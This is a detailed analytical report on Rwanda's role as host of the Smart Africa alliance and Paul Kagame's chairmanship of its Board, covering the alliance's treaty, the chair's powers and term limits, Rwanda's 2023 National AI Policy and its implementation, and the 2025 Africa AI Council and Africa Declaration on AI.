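# Rwanda and Paul Kagame as Host and Chair of Smart Africa

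## How Rwanda came to host and chair Smart Africa, and what the two roles allow (2013–2023)

Smart Africa is an alliance of African governments, companies and international bodies that promotes digital technology and aims for a single African digital market by 2030. Seven heads of state launched it at a summit in Kigali, Rwanda's capital, in October 2013, and by November 2025 it had 42 member states. Its permanent staff, the Secretariat, works in Kigali. Its highest body is the Board, which includes the members' heads of state and government, the head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology), an African Union commissioner and companies in the top membership tier. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, has chaired the Board since it first met in 2014. Smart Africa later took up artificial intelligence, with an AI Blueprint for governments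 and, in 2025, an Africa AI Council.

Hosting and chairing are separate roles. The Rwandan state hosts Smart Africa under a contract with the alliance and, since 2023, under a treaty. Kagame chairs it as one head of state among others, and they can in principle choose somebody else.

By 2013 Rwanda had been promoting digital technology for more than a decade. Vision 2020, the government's development plan from 2000, aimed to turn a landlocked farming country into a knowledge economy, and a series of five-year technology plans followed. In 2007 Kigali hosted Connect Africa, an ITU summit on extending networks across the continent. Kagame also took on digital posts abroad. The biography in ITU's *H.E. President Paul Kagame* (2023) lists him as co-chair of the Broadband Commission, an ITU-backed body that lobbies for wider internet access. It also lists several continental offices, including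 chair of the African Union in 2018–2019.

### From a summit to a secretariat

The first Transform Africa Summit met in Kigali from 28 to 31 October 2013, and on the 29th the heads of state approved the Smart Africa Manifesto. It had seven signatories, according to Paul Kagame's website (2014), which names Uganda, Kenya, Mali, Burkina Faso, Gabon and South Sudan; Rwanda is the seventh. In the Manifesto's five principles, which Smart Africa (2021) later annexed to its treaty, governments promise to put information and communications technology (ICT) at the centre of their development plans, to widen access to broadband, to use ICT to make the state more efficient and accountable, to put the private sector first, and to use technology for sustainable development. An alliance of states, international bodies and companies would help countries carry out these promises and track their progress.

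Only the last line of the Manifesto gives Rwanda anything in particular. Under it, the alliance organises the Transform Africa Summit in Kigali every two years. The Manifesto names no chair and no seat for a secretariat, so in 2013 Rwanda had secured only the conference.

Three months later, at its Addis Ababa summit of 30–31 January 2014, the African Union Assembly endorsed the outcomes of the earlier summit "hosted by H.E. Paul Kagame" and accepted the alliance as the framework for carrying out the Manifesto. The endorsement takes up one paragraph of the African Union's *Decision on the Report of Heads of State and Government Orientation Committee*, a long text on the Union's development programme. It gave continental standing to the Manifesto, which had seven signatures, but conferred no office on Kagame or Rwanda. The same decision helps explain why Kagame became chair. It records him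 briefing the other leaders on an East African ICT project, as part of a scheme in which individual presidents sponsor infrastructure projects. The African Union Commission later placed Smart Africa within that scheme, in *AU Commission Hosts SMART Africa Board & Steering Committee* (2018). Kagame was therefore already responsible for a digital project among his peers when the alliance needed a leader, and it is a fairly safe inference that they accepted him for this reason.

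Kagame hosted the first Board meeting in Malabo, the capital of Equatorial Guinea, on 27 June 2014, the last day of another African Union summit. The Board shared out eight priorities, each with a lead country:

- Rwanda took smart cities
- Uganda took data and measurement
- Gabon took the ICT industry
- South Sudan took digital literacy
- Burkina Faso took the scholarship fund
- Senegal took the green economy
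- Kenya took the digital economy
- Mali took the private sector and entrepreneurship

Rwanda got one theme to lead, as did the other six signatories and Senegal. The alliance still works this way, with one state volunteering to lead each flagship project on behalf of all members. Kagame also pledged an initial $200,000 to the scholarship fund, which would pay for African students to take master's degrees and professional certificates in ICT.

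The Secretariat came a year and a half later. At the Board's third session, in Addis Ababa on 31 January 2016, Rwanda's foreign minister, Louise Mushikiwabo, and the Secretariat's first head, Hamadoun Touré, signed the host country agreement that put the headquarters in Kigali. Touré said the office was three weeks old. The account on Paul Kagame's website (2016) mentions no rival bid to host the headquarters. The alliance then had 11 member states: Angola, Burkina Faso, Chad, Côte d'Ivoire, Gabon, Kenya, Mali, Rwanda, Senegal, South Sudan and Uganda.

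Touré, a Malian, ran the ITU until the end of 2014, so he was its head when the Manifesto was adopted. The Rwandan daily The New Times reported that in February 2019 a Board meeting chaired by Kagame appointed his successor, Lacina Koné, an Ivorian who had been running an IT firm active in Mali and Côte d'Ivoire. Koné was still Director General on 1 December 2026, when he launched a new AI network, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026). In nearly eleven years, no Rwandan has headed the Secretariat in Kigali. This counts against the idea that Rwanda treats the office as its own, though it doesn't settle how much Rwanda influences the staff.

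### Growth without a clear legal form

Membership grew from 11 states in January 2016 to 24 in February 2019. Opening the ninth Board meeting, held online during the Covid pandemic, Kagame welcomed seven more, including Algeria and Morocco, which brought the total to 31. Eswatini became the 37th member in April 2023. There were 41 members by December 2024, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission concludes an "administrative arrangement" with 'Smart Africa'*, and 42 in 2025.

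The alliance's legal form developed more slowly. In April 2021 France's development agency, AFD (2021), gave the Secretariat €200,000 for work on data protection and described it as "a non-governmental organization registered in Kigali". Three years earlier the African Union Commission had called Smart Africa an initiative within one of its own schemes. Both descriptions were defensible. Heads of state ran the alliance, but they had signed a declaration, not a treaty, and the Secretariat's only known source of official standing was its contract with Rwanda. Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's ICT minister, took a similar view in a 2023 interview with TechAfrica News, tracing the alliance's establishment to the host country agreement. She dated this to ten years earlier, which fits the Manifesto better than the 2016 agreement. She said the alliance needed something more formal as more states and partners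 joined.

The Smart Africa Agreement of 10 November 2021 makes the alliance a multilateral organisation with legal personality. The Diplomatic Insight (2021) reported that Kagame chaired the online Board meeting that day.

Rwanda's parliament ratified the treaty on 20 April 2023, but accounts differ on how many states had ratified it before then. The Government of Rwanda's weekly digest, *RWANDAWORKS* (2023), named Angola, Djibouti, Guinea and Tunisia as the earlier states. Smart Africa's own announcement, which ran in The Guardian Nigeria as *5 Heads of States including a King, 44 ministers* (2023), called Rwanda the fifth, and Ingabire spoke of "about five". *Rwanda ratifies Smart Africa Alliance agreement*, in the Zimbabwean newspaper Business Times, reported that 20 member states had already "ratified" the treaty at the 2021 Board meeting. That cannot be right as worded, because states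 ratify treaties at home, under their own constitutions, and the Board meeting was a video conference held on the treaty's date.

The treaty needed only five members to enter into force, so if 20 states had ratified it in 2021, it would already have been in force for well over a year and Rwanda's vote would have changed nothing. Most likely the 20 states adopted or signed the text at the meeting. The treaty's loose drafting may have added to the confusion, since in the French version it enters into force after "ratification and/or adoption" by five members, which officials evidently took to mean ratification.

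Rwanda's ratification of the treaty turned Smart Africa into an international organisation a few days before the alliance's tenth-anniversary summit. Rwanda had taken 17 months to ratify, which is not especially fast for the host. The treaty gave the remaining 31 of the alliance's then 36 members up to a year to join.

### What the host can do

The treaty mostly assigns the host duties. Rwanda must give the Secretariat the privileges and immunities that a 1947 United Nations convention grants to the UN's specialised agencies, such as protection from lawsuits, inviolable premises and exemption from tax. Rwanda is also the depositary, the government that keeps the instruments of ratification. This work is clerical, and the treaty is inconsistent about it. One paragraph of Article XIV sends the original instruments to the Secretariat, and another sends them to the host government.

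Article II puts the seat in Kigali but lets the member states move it to another state if necessary. It sets no special majority for this. A move would need a simple majority of the states present and voting if it counts as an ordinary Board decision, or two-thirds if it counts as an amendment. Rwanda has no veto in either case. The treaty also defines a host country agreement as a contract with "a" member state, without naming Rwanda.

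To protect the staff from pressure by the host government, the treaty also bars the Director General and the staff from seeking or taking instructions from any government, and requires every member state not to try to influence them. The wording is close to the UN Charter's rules for the UN Secretariat. The Director General hires the staff from as wide a spread of African countries as possible. On paper, hosting gives Rwanda no say over the Secretariat's work beyond the one vote that every member has. Having the Secretariat in the country may well bring Rwanda some prestige and easier access to the people who draft the alliance's plans, but these advantages are hard to measure.

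The Manifesto, which is still annexed to the treaty, calls for a summit in Kigali every two years, but practice has moved away from this. The first five summits took place in Kigali. The sixth, in April 2023, went to Victoria Falls in Zimbabwe, which won "against bids from the other 36 members" according to Namibian Sun's *Zimbabwe to host Transform Africa Summit* (2023). This is surely an exaggeration, as it would put Rwanda among the losing bidders, but it does suggest a competition. The seventh met in Conakry, Guinea, from 12 to 14 November 2025, as announced in Smart Africa's *Transform Africa Summit 2025 (TAS2025)* (2025). Rwanda has given up, or at least not enforced, the only privilege the Manifesto gave it.

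### What the chair can do

Under Article VI, the Board elects its chair from among the member states' heads of state. The Board appoints the Director General and sets their salary, approves the annual plan and budget, fixes membership fees, and can restrict a member's voting rights or access to funding. The ITU, the African Union and the companies have seats on the Board, but only states can vote.

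The chair's main formal advantage is the casting vote. Suppose 30 of the 42 member states attend a meeting and split 15 to 15 over next year's budget. The 12 absent states don't count, because the treaty requires only a majority of those present and voting. The chair's vote breaks the tie, so Rwanda's side wins. If one state switches sides and the vote becomes 16 to 14 against Rwanda, Kagame can't overturn the result.

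The power of the casting vote depends on the subject. In a tie over the budget or the choice of a Director General for a five-year term, the chair's vote would settle the matter, because these decisions take effect inside the Secretariat and require nothing further from governments at home. If the same 15–15 split concerned a common rule on mobile roaming charges, Rwanda's side would win again, but states keep their national sovereignty in how they apply the Board's decisions. Another article obliges members to carry out those decisions in good faith, and the treaty doesn't explain how the two provisions fit together. In practice, a government that voted against the rule could decline to apply it, and the chair could not compel it to.

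On the largest questions, a tied vote defeats the proposal. Amending the treaty takes two-thirds of the member states meeting as the Board, which is 20 of the 30 in this example, or 28 if the rule means all 42. The published accounts of Board meetings from 2014 to 2023 describe no tied or otherwise contested votes, so the casting vote may never have been used.

The chair also has some smaller powers. He can invite observers and experts to the Board, and international organisations may attend only at his invitation. When an African state outside the treaty asks to join in the alliance's activities, he receives the request and passes it to the Board with his opinion. If two members disagree about what the treaty means and negotiation fails, he sets up a mediation committee and names its presiding mediator if the parties cannot agree on one. If mediation also fails, the member states outside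 the dispute settle it by a two-thirds vote. The treaty does not require the chair to step aside from choosing the mediator when his own country is a party to the dispute.

Kagame chairs the Board, but its agenda comes from the Steering Committee, where ICT ministers sit with the ITU, the African Union and the larger company members. The committee also reviews the budget and recommends new flagship projects. The African Union's infrastructure commissioner and the head of the ITU co-chaired it in 2018 and again at the time of the ninth Board meeting. At a two-day session in February 2018, the committee approved the Secretariat's internal policies and action plans, a roaming hub, the bulk purchase of submarine-cable capacity and a start-up investment fund. The Board meets rarely. Its tenth meeting was in November 2021, more than seven years after its first, although the programme of the Transform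 Africa Summit (2023) states that it meets twice a year.

The body Kagame has chaired for a decade seldom meets or votes, so he probably gets more from the visibility of the role than from its rules. He opens the sessions, speaks for the alliance and appears with each new partner, which gives him influence that the treaty neither grants nor limits.

### How long the chair's term runs

Under the treaty, the Board elects the chair for three years and may renew the term once, for a total of six years. Kagame had already chaired Smart Africa for more than seven years when the treaty was adopted.

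Kagame was not in breach of the limit at that point, because it did not yet exist. Article XV also lets the organs already in place continue until their mandates expire. Whether this covers the chair is debatable, since the treaty lists the Board as an organ but not its chair. Even if it does, the clause only works for a mandate with a known end, and no published document gives the length of Kagame's mandate before the treaty. The possible end dates depend on when the count begins.

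| Count starts from | First term ends | Second term ends |
|---|---|---|
| First Board meeting, June 2014 | June 2017 | June 2020 |
| Adoption of the treaty, November 2021 | November 2024 | November 2027 |
| Entry into force, April 2023 | April 2026 | April 2029 |

A treaty obligation usually starts when the treaty enters into force. If the old mandate had to expire first, the count would start even later. Counting from 2014 makes little sense because it would apply the rule to years before it was written.

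By either plausible count, Kagame would have needed a renewal by now, in November 2024 or April 2026. There is no traceable public record, at least in English, of the Board electing him in 2014 or later, or renewing his term. He was still chair in November 2025, when allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025) named him as such. The evidence for 2026 is weaker. A photo caption in Sugira's *One year later, Africa's AI drive shifts toward execution* still gives him the title, but the photo dates from November 2025. No report names a successor.

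A vote may have taken place despite the missing record, since the Board meets behind closed doors and the details of its elections belong in a separate rules document. But the press does report the alliance's other appointments. The New Times covered Koné's the same day. When the council of ICT ministers chose Tatenda Mavetera as its chair for two years, Africa News Agency's *Smart Africa appoints new leadership and expands to 42 countries* (2025) reported the length of the term and who was leaving office. Nobody outside the Board can check Kagame's tenure against the treaty, but Koné's is easy to check. The treaty allows a Director General two five-year terms, and he started in March 2019, so even on the strictest count he could stay until March 2029.

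## Rwanda's 2023 AI policy and Smart Africa's own AI plans

Rwanda's Cabinet approved the National AI Policy on 20 April 2023, according to Access Partnership's *Rwandan government approves National AI Policy*. Smart Africa had finished its AI Blueprint about 17 months earlier, so it can't have based the blueprint on Rwanda's finished policy. It could still have drawn on a Rwandan draft, or Rwanda could have borrowed from Smart Africa.

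### What Rwanda's policy contains

*The National AI Policy*, published by Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, aims to make Rwanda "Africa's Centre of Excellence in Artificial Intelligence". Its fourteen recommendations cover six priority areas: skills, computing infrastructure, data, government adoption, private-sector adoption, and ethical guidelines. The government would, for example, fund AI degrees and research fellowships, attract students and specialists from abroad, set up a Presidential Council on AI, and invest in AI start-ups alongside specialist funds.

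A five-year plan starting in the 2023/24 financial year breaks the recommendations into 75 activities, nearly all with a named lead body. The education ministry leads on schools and most university courses. The Rwanda Information Society Authority, the government's IT agency, leads on cloud computing, and the utilities regulator, RURA, leads on ethics. C4IR Rwanda, the technology policy centre linked to the World Economic Forum, shares the work on data with the ICT ministry and helps develop five national AI projects. A new Responsible AI Office inside the ICT ministry would both coordinate and evaluate the plan, so the evaluation would not be independent.

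Ingabire, the ICT minister, has said that "70 per cent of the policy is focused on skills" (quoted in Nkurunziza, 2026, *Rwanda's AI Ambition Takes Shape as Cabinet Approves New Agency*). But the skills area of the published plan has 21 of the 75 activities and four of the 14 recommendations, under 30% in both cases. The share stays below half even when workshops and training sessions in the other areas are included. She may have meant the share of the budget, which the published text omits.

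The New Times reported in 2023 that the policy would cost $76.5 million over five years and that at least $1.2 million of this, or about 1.6%, had funding. The government estimated that the country's AI sector could be worth $589 million over the same period.

Most of the indicators are simple counts, such as the number of professionals trained, the size of open datasets in bytes, and the number of AI systems used in government. The published text gives no targets for them, so it is hard to tell when the government has fallen short.

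In the policy, the ministry acknowledges "significant risks" with many applications of AI but doesn't list them, and refers readers to separate ethical guidelines from RURA. iAfrica lists the framework's five principles as beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability. RURA is to promote the guidelines, consult industry and the public every year, and issue a new version every three years. The plan also provides for AI ethics duties in government departments and for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

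The ICT ministry and RURA developed the policy with C4IR Rwanda, a non-profit called The Future Society, and FAIR Forward, a programme that Germany's development agency, GIZ, runs for the German development ministry, BMZ. GIZ had already opened a Digital Transformation Center in Kigali with the Rwandan government in May 2019, according to Devex's *Inside Germany's drive to democratize AI*. Rwanda engaged The Future Society through FAIR Forward in 2020–2021, according to *AI Commons for Humanity* (2020), a session at the Internet Governance Forum. More than 120 people took part in the consultations. One online copy of the policy, *The National AI Policy of Rwanda* (2022), from the Ministry of ICT and Innovation, is dated April 2022, a year before the Cabinet approved it.

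### The AI Blueprint

South Africa volunteered to lead the flagship project on AI and led the work on the Blueprint. The International Science Council (2025) also describes South Africa as instrumental in the Blueprint's development. Three consultants from the firm GFA Consulting wrote the text (Sedola, Pescino and Greene, 2021, *Artificial Intelligence for Africa Blueprint*), with support from Germany's BMZ and GIZ. A library record lists the Blueprint under two of its editors (Mashishi and Marwala, 2021, *Artificial Intelligence for Africa*) and dates it to 10 November 2021, the same day as the Smart Africa Agreement.

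The eight editors were a South African official, three academics from the University of Johannesburg, two GIZ staff and two members of the Secretariat. None represented the Rwandan government, though Rwanda appears in the list of contributors, along with Uganda, the African Union, Microsoft and others. South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, and Koné, the Director General, wrote the forewords, but Kagame did not write one.

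The two documents cover much the same ground, but the Blueprint advises all African governments and also proposes joint projects for the continent.

| Subject | AI Blueprint (2021) | National AI Policy (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Coding and logic from primary school; a network of African AI research centres | AI in the school curriculum; apprenticeships; visas for foreign talent |
| Data | AI-ready public data as a shared asset, across borders where possible | A task force on data sharing; a programme to make Rwandan public data AI-ready |
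| Computing | A pan-African cloud that pools national capacity | Cheaper access to foreign clouds; a continental data centre in Rwanda |
| Regulation | Mostly codes, standards and sandboxes, with binding law where these fail; common data protection rules | Training for regulators; sandboxes; RURA's guidelines |
| Risk | Biased data, loss of privacy, inequality, dependence on foreign platforms | General acknowledgement, with detail left to RURA's guidelines |

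Rwanda's policy and Smart Africa's plans differ most on computing. Sedola and colleagues cite the high cost of storing and processing data in Africa. They propose an inventory of the computing capacity African countries already have, then a shared cloud platform to connect it, with common rules on who may use it.

Rwanda's policy starts from the same problem. Its first goal is to give Rwandan companies and researchers better access to international cloud services, and its second is for Rwanda to host cloud infrastructure for the region and the continent. Six activities support the second goal, including a feasibility study, land allocation and a faster internet connection. The indicator is a blueprint for the data centre, so the government could meet it without building anything.

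Under the alliance's scheme, a start-up in Senegal, for example, could run its models on pooled computing capacity, some of it perhaps in Senegal, which already has a supercomputer. Under Rwanda's plan, it would be a customer of a data centre in Rwanda. Both schemes would reduce Africa's reliance on computing elsewhere, but only Rwanda's would make Rwanda the hub.

### Which document influenced which

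An early Rwandan draft could have shaped the Blueprint by Sedola and colleagues, since the two projects overlapped in 2020–2021 and Rwanda was a contributor. But the Blueprint mentions Rwanda's policy in only one sentence, which says that work on it had begun. Its lessons on strategy come from Canada, Singapore, China, Germany, Kenya and Mauritius, among others. It mainly uses Rwanda for examples of AI in use, such as Digital Umuganda, a start-up that collects recordings of spoken Kinyarwanda. This limited coverage makes it less likely that Rwanda, though the host country, steered the project.

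The dates fit better with Rwanda borrowing from the Blueprint than the reverse. BMZ (2022) promoted the Blueprint as a model for national strategies, and Rwanda's text is dated five months after the Blueprint. Both documents use the phrase "AI-ready data" and recommend sandboxes. But these were common ideas by then, and work on Rwanda's policy had started before the Blueprint came out. The published policy mentions Smart Africa only once, in a list of 11 platforms and organisations for Rwanda to join or work with. This is an odd entry for a body that Rwanda already hosted and chaired, and it suggests that the drafters weren't thinking of the alliance as a way to spread their ideas.

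Most of the resemblance probably comes from the shared donor, GIZ, whose FAIR Forward program supported both projects. Kim Schulte, FAIR Forward's regional focal point for Africa, was an editor of the Blueprint and presented Rwanda's drafting process at the Internet Governance Forum in 2020. The consultants are a less likely source of the resemblance, because GFA Consulting worked on one project and The Future Society on the other.

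Other countries later learned from Rwanda. In February 2022, as Ghana began drafting its AI strategy, officials from the two countries held a workshop to share their experience, according to a GIZ playbook on AI policy (2025). Smart Africa and GIZ supported Ghana's drafting, with The Future Society as contractor. This is the best-documented case of Rwanda's AI policy work reaching another member state through a project that the alliance supported. The workshop took place 14 months before Rwanda's Cabinet approved the policy, so Ghana was learning from a draft. Ghana finished its strategy in October 2022 but had still not enacted it by February 2025.

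Ingabire sees this kind of copying as the alliance's purpose. When Benamara (2023) suggested to her in *Harmonized Regulations and Policies Key to Innovation and Growth in Africa* that other African countries needed a blueprint based on successes like Rwanda's, she replied, "That's exactly why the Smart Africa Alliance exists". She argued that successes stay isolated when countries share them only in bilateral exchanges, whereas Smart Africa gives everyone one place to learn from them. She added that a start-up can't easily grow across Africa if it has to comply with more than 20 sets of regulations. Her examples were e-government and healthcare, and she didn't claim that Rwanda's AI policy had spread in this way.

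GIZ runs a project from Smart Africa's headquarters in Kigali that helps member states write AI policies, according to GIZ's description, last updated in July 2026. The project could draw on Rwanda's policy, since Rwandan officials are nearby, but nothing published shows that it uses the policy as its template. South Africa was slow to follow the Blueprint at home. It published its *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* for comment only in April 2026, as the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (2026) announced in the government gazette.

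### What Rwanda has carried out

Rwanda did some of the groundwork on time or early. In October 2022, before the policy had formal approval, the ICT ministry released a framework for measuring the country's AI readiness, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Information Communication Technology and Innovation released AI readiness and maturity*. The policy called for an AI office within its first year, and by June 2024 a ministry official had told The New Times that one existed.

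Rwanda rose from tenth in Africa in 2021 to third in 2023 in the Government AI Readiness Index, according to The New Times' *How AI readiness places Rwanda on the continental pedestal*. This is the clearest measured gain so far, because the country's AI policy includes its position in such an index among its indicators. But the measure is partly circular, since adopting an AI policy was one reason Rwanda ranked higher.

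Projects that reach the public have fewer demonstrated results. In 2023 the acting head of C4IR Rwanda, Joris Cyizere, pointed to Babyl, a telemedicine service whose nurses used an AI tool to decide how urgently callers needed care. Babyl had over 2.6 million registered patients and handled up to 4,000 consultations a day. These figures cover the whole service and don't measure whether the AI tool improved care. Babyl's British parent company, Babylon, collapsed later that year.

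The main successor is the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, which C4IR Rwanda hosts with money from the Gates Foundation. The foundation first committed $7.5 million over three years and had raised this to $17.5 million by October 2025, according to The New Times' *Key projects as Rwanda's AI hub funding rises to Rwf25bn* (2025). The hub has five flagship projects:

- telemedicine with automated triage in Kinyarwanda
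- forecasts of demand for medicines
- ultrasound scans that nurses can carry out with little training
- farming advice by phone
- automatic marking of primary school tests

The minister of state for ICT, Yves Iradukunda, expected the first applications to be running in 2026. There are no published results so far.

The government's larger targets include fifty AI use cases by 2029, according to the University of Rwanda, and an AI contribution of up to 6% of GDP. It is too early to judge the first target. The second has no firm date, and is nearly impossible to judge without one and a definition of what counts as AI's contribution.

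Much of the policy seems to be behind schedule. In April 2026, in the third year of the five-year plan, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) was still urging Rwanda to put it into operation. UNDP's *Assessing Rwanda's Potential in Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Innovation* (2026) also recommended a dedicated fund for AI start-ups, though the policy had already proposed a state co-investment fund. It found that local companies and universities still often relied on expensive foreign cloud services, so the plan to supply computing to the whole continent is still far from being achieved. The OECD's policy database lists the policy as not yet evaluated.

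### The National AI Agency

In June 2026 a Cabinet meeting under Kagame approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency. It will take over the work of the ministry's AI office and cover research, skills, investment, ethics and international partnerships. Nkurunziza noted at the time that the government had not published the agency's structure or a timetable.

iAfrica presented Rwanda as the first country in Africa with a dedicated, standalone national AI institution. This is wrong, or at best true only under a very narrow definition. Ethiopia has had a state Artificial Intelligence Institute since the early 2020s, and Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025) ranked Ethiopia and Egypt highest on the continent, partly for their strong institutions. Sedola and colleagues had mentioned Egypt's National Council for Artificial Intelligence back in 2021, though a council is not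 quite the same thing as an agency.

Rwanda was early to adopt a national AI policy, but it was not the first African country to do so. The OECD counts it among four "early movers", and its *AI governance in Africa* puts Mauritius (2018) and Egypt (2020) ahead of it. iAfrica and Access Partnership both incorrectly call Rwanda the first.

### Criticism of the policy, and the government's answers

Plantinga, Shilongo and colleagues (2024) argued in *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa* that many African AI policies have emerged without enough thought about whether they are feasible or suit local conditions. Rwanda's funding gap in 2023 is a good example. Cyizere answered that the policy fits the country's priorities, strengths and weaknesses, and that a national strategy is "a good start" which the government will have to adapt as the technology changes. Ingabire answers that skills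 have to come first because Rwanda can't build its own solutions without them. Both answers are reasonable, but neither explains where the other $75 million was to come from.

Much of the money so far has come from abroad. The Gates Foundation's $17.5 million alone equals nearly a quarter of the policy's estimated cost, though it may not all go to activities in the plan. In *Advancing science through the development of artificial intelligence* (2026), Hanyurwimfura, a professor at the University of Rwanda, warned that international research partnerships tend to last only as long as a single project, so their effects don't last. Iradukunda told senators that the hub's budget would keep growing and that part of it would go to local start-ups. This addresses the concern about short projects better than the concern about reliance on foreign money.

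Critics also worry about dependence on foreign companies. In 2026 Rwanda signed a three-year memorandum with Anthropic, the American company behind the AI model Claude, to bring AI tools and training to public servants and the health system. Neither side has released the full terms. Ayantola Alayande, a researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance, called it "a nice way to put market capture" in Devex's *Is Anthropic building Rwanda's AI future — or its dependence?* and saw little in it that would build local capacity. Thompson Gyedu Kwarkye, who compared Rwanda's policy with Ghana's, was more positive in University College Dublin's *AI policies in Africa* (2025), written before the Anthropic deal. He described Rwanda as "defensive" towards global technology powers and willing to work with partners that let it follow its own policy.

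The government shares the concern, at least in public. In a September 2026 speech, Prime Minister Justin Nsengiyumva proposed three questions for testing AI sovereignty, which show whether a country is taking part in the AI economy or is merely a market for it (Whitehead, 2026, *'A Market, Not a Participant'*). Under the Anthropic agreement, Rwanda could be either, depending on whether Rwandans end up building their own systems or only using Anthropic's.

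The lack of binding rules is the hardest criticism to answer. Hanyurwimfura pointed to a lack of clear enforcement mechanisms and of capacity to monitor compliance, but he also called the 2023 policy "forthcoming", so his account may be partly out of date. iAfrica reported that RURA can act against AI systems that breach the ethical guidelines, but the published policy sets out no such power. It tells RURA to promote and update the guidelines, and it measures success by how many companies and government institutions use them, which makes sense only if they are voluntary. Rwanda's 2021 data protection law is binding, but it covers only personal data.

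Victor Muvunyi, a senior technologist at the ICT ministry, replied for the government in June 2024 that the policy was meant to guide responsible development and that the new AI office would see to its implementation. The New Times reported that specific regulations would follow. Two years later UNDP was still recommending sector guidelines, regular audits and transparency standards. The new agency could take these on, but the Cabinet's announcement didn't mention any power to impose penalties.

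## The Kigali summit, the Africa AI Council and Kagame's wider role in AI governance (2025–2026)

On 4 February 2025, at a high-level meeting on AI for Africa in Rabat, Morocco, the Smart Africa Secretariat announced the Africa AI Council, a body to advise the whole continent. *Smart Africa Forms AI Council to Shape Africa's AI Future* (Benamara, 2025) describes a plan for 15 members from government, business, civil society and universities. It quotes Koné, the Director General, but neither Kagame nor any Rwandan minister.

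Rwanda was still involved from the start through C4IR Rwanda. The centre and Qhala, a Kenyan technology firm, agreed to help Smart Africa write the Council's strategy and set up the office that would run it. The Gates Foundation gave Qhala start-up money for the strategic plan. By May the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, had joined them, as Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) noted in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*. This documented Rwandan influence on the Council came from a policy centre in Kigali rather than from Kagame's position as chair.

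Smart Africa meant to present the 15 members in Kigali in April. It missed that date by seven months.

### The Global AI Summit on Africa

Rwanda's ICT ministry and C4IR Rwanda, working with the World Economic Forum, hosted the summit at the Kigali Convention Centre on 3 and 4 April 2025. It was not a Smart Africa event, although the alliance has its headquarters in Kigali and the participants backed one of its projects. The programme on C4IR Rwanda's *Global AI Summit on Africa 2025* (2025) lists Koné as one panellist among many. Kagame shared the main session with Togo's president, Faure Gnassingbé, and the heads of the African Union Commission and the ITU, among others. More than 1,000 people attended, according to UNDP's *Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa* (Ochieng, 2025).

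Smart Africa's Steering Committee endorsed the Council at a separate meeting in Kigali on the summit's first day. The committee wanted the Council to lead continental coordination on computing, data, skills, industrial uses and governance, according to the communiqué that Njoya (2025) quoted in *40 African Nations Unite to Form AI Council*. The Secretariat was to consult the member states and bring a plan for running the Council to the next Transform Africa Summit. CIO Africa's *Smart Africa Endorses Africa AI Council* listed that summit for Kigali in July, but it met in Conakry in November, so Rwanda did not host the Council's formal launch.

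In his speech Kagame argued that a few countries dominate AI, that geopolitical competition is overshadowing its benefits, and that Africa must avoid having to catch up again. According to BB Kigali FM's *President Kagame addresses the inaugural Global AI Summit in Kigali*, he said governments and companies should first invest in fast internet and a stable power supply. He thanked the African Union, Smart Africa and the ITU for championing the Council, and didn't claim credit for himself or Rwanda. A polite host would probably say the same whatever his own role had been, but his account fits the record, in which the Secretariat and the Steering Committee took the formal steps.

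### The Africa Declaration and its $60 billion fund

On 4 April the head of C4IR Rwanda, Crystal Rugege, unveiled the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, according to The New Times' *What the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence means*. Qhala, Smart Africa and C4IR Rwanda had coordinated the drafting among more than 50 countries, The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI declaration at global summit* (2025) reported. The signatories aim to use AI to make African economies more competitive, to make Africa a leader in ethical and inclusive AI adoption, and to promote responsible development of the technology. The full text, in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*, turns these aims into more specific commitments:

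- AI education at all levels, stronger PhD programmes and a scientific panel of African experts
- shared open datasets and open AI models, with common rules for data protection
- computing capacity spread across all regions of the continent
- "Africa-first" public procurement, and hubs to help start-ups grow
- a $60 billion Africa AI Fund
- national AI policies that follow the African Union's AI strategy
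- an Africa AI Council under Smart Africa's Steering Committee

The declaration has 54 signatories: the African Union, Smart Africa and 52 states. Ministers and officials signed it rather than heads of state, and it has no ratification procedure or penalties. The Democratic Republic of Congo and Tanzania are not among the signatories, although C4IR Rwanda listed Tanzania's education minister as a summit speaker. The war in eastern Congo is a likely reason for the Congolese absence.

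Smart Africa has no more than 42 member states, so at least ten of the signatories were outside the alliance. By hosting the summit, the Rwandan government helped the Council win support that Smart Africa's own bodies could not have given it. The commitments don't particularly favour Rwanda. Those on computing are closer to the shared cloud in Smart Africa's AI Blueprint than to Rwanda's plan to host a data centre for the continent.

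Steve Mbego of CIO Africa called the declaration bold and comprehensive but also "very, very fluffy in parts", in a review quoted in *The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a blog commentary. The $60 billion fund is a good example. The signatories agreed that it "will be established" with public, private and philanthropic money to pay for infrastructure, African AI companies, training and research, but they named no contributors, manager or deadline. The declaration contains no pledge by any state, although the blog commentary describes the $60 billion as money that states pledged. If the 52 states had to raise it alone, each would have to contribute an average of about $1.15 billion, which is 15 times the estimated cost of Rwanda's five-year AI policy.

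In January 2026 the fund was still "largely on paper", according to News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026). A Senegalese official had complained of unclear governance, while a Moroccan official took the fund's costing as a sign of serious intent. More than 20 African countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it, which makes large government contributions unlikely. News Ghana made some mistakes, such as listing the Democratic Republic of Congo as a signatory and saying the Council would oversee the fund, a role the declaration doesn't give it. But its main point seems to hold, because there is no public record of anyone paying into the fund by December 2026, and the money committed to date appears to be zero.

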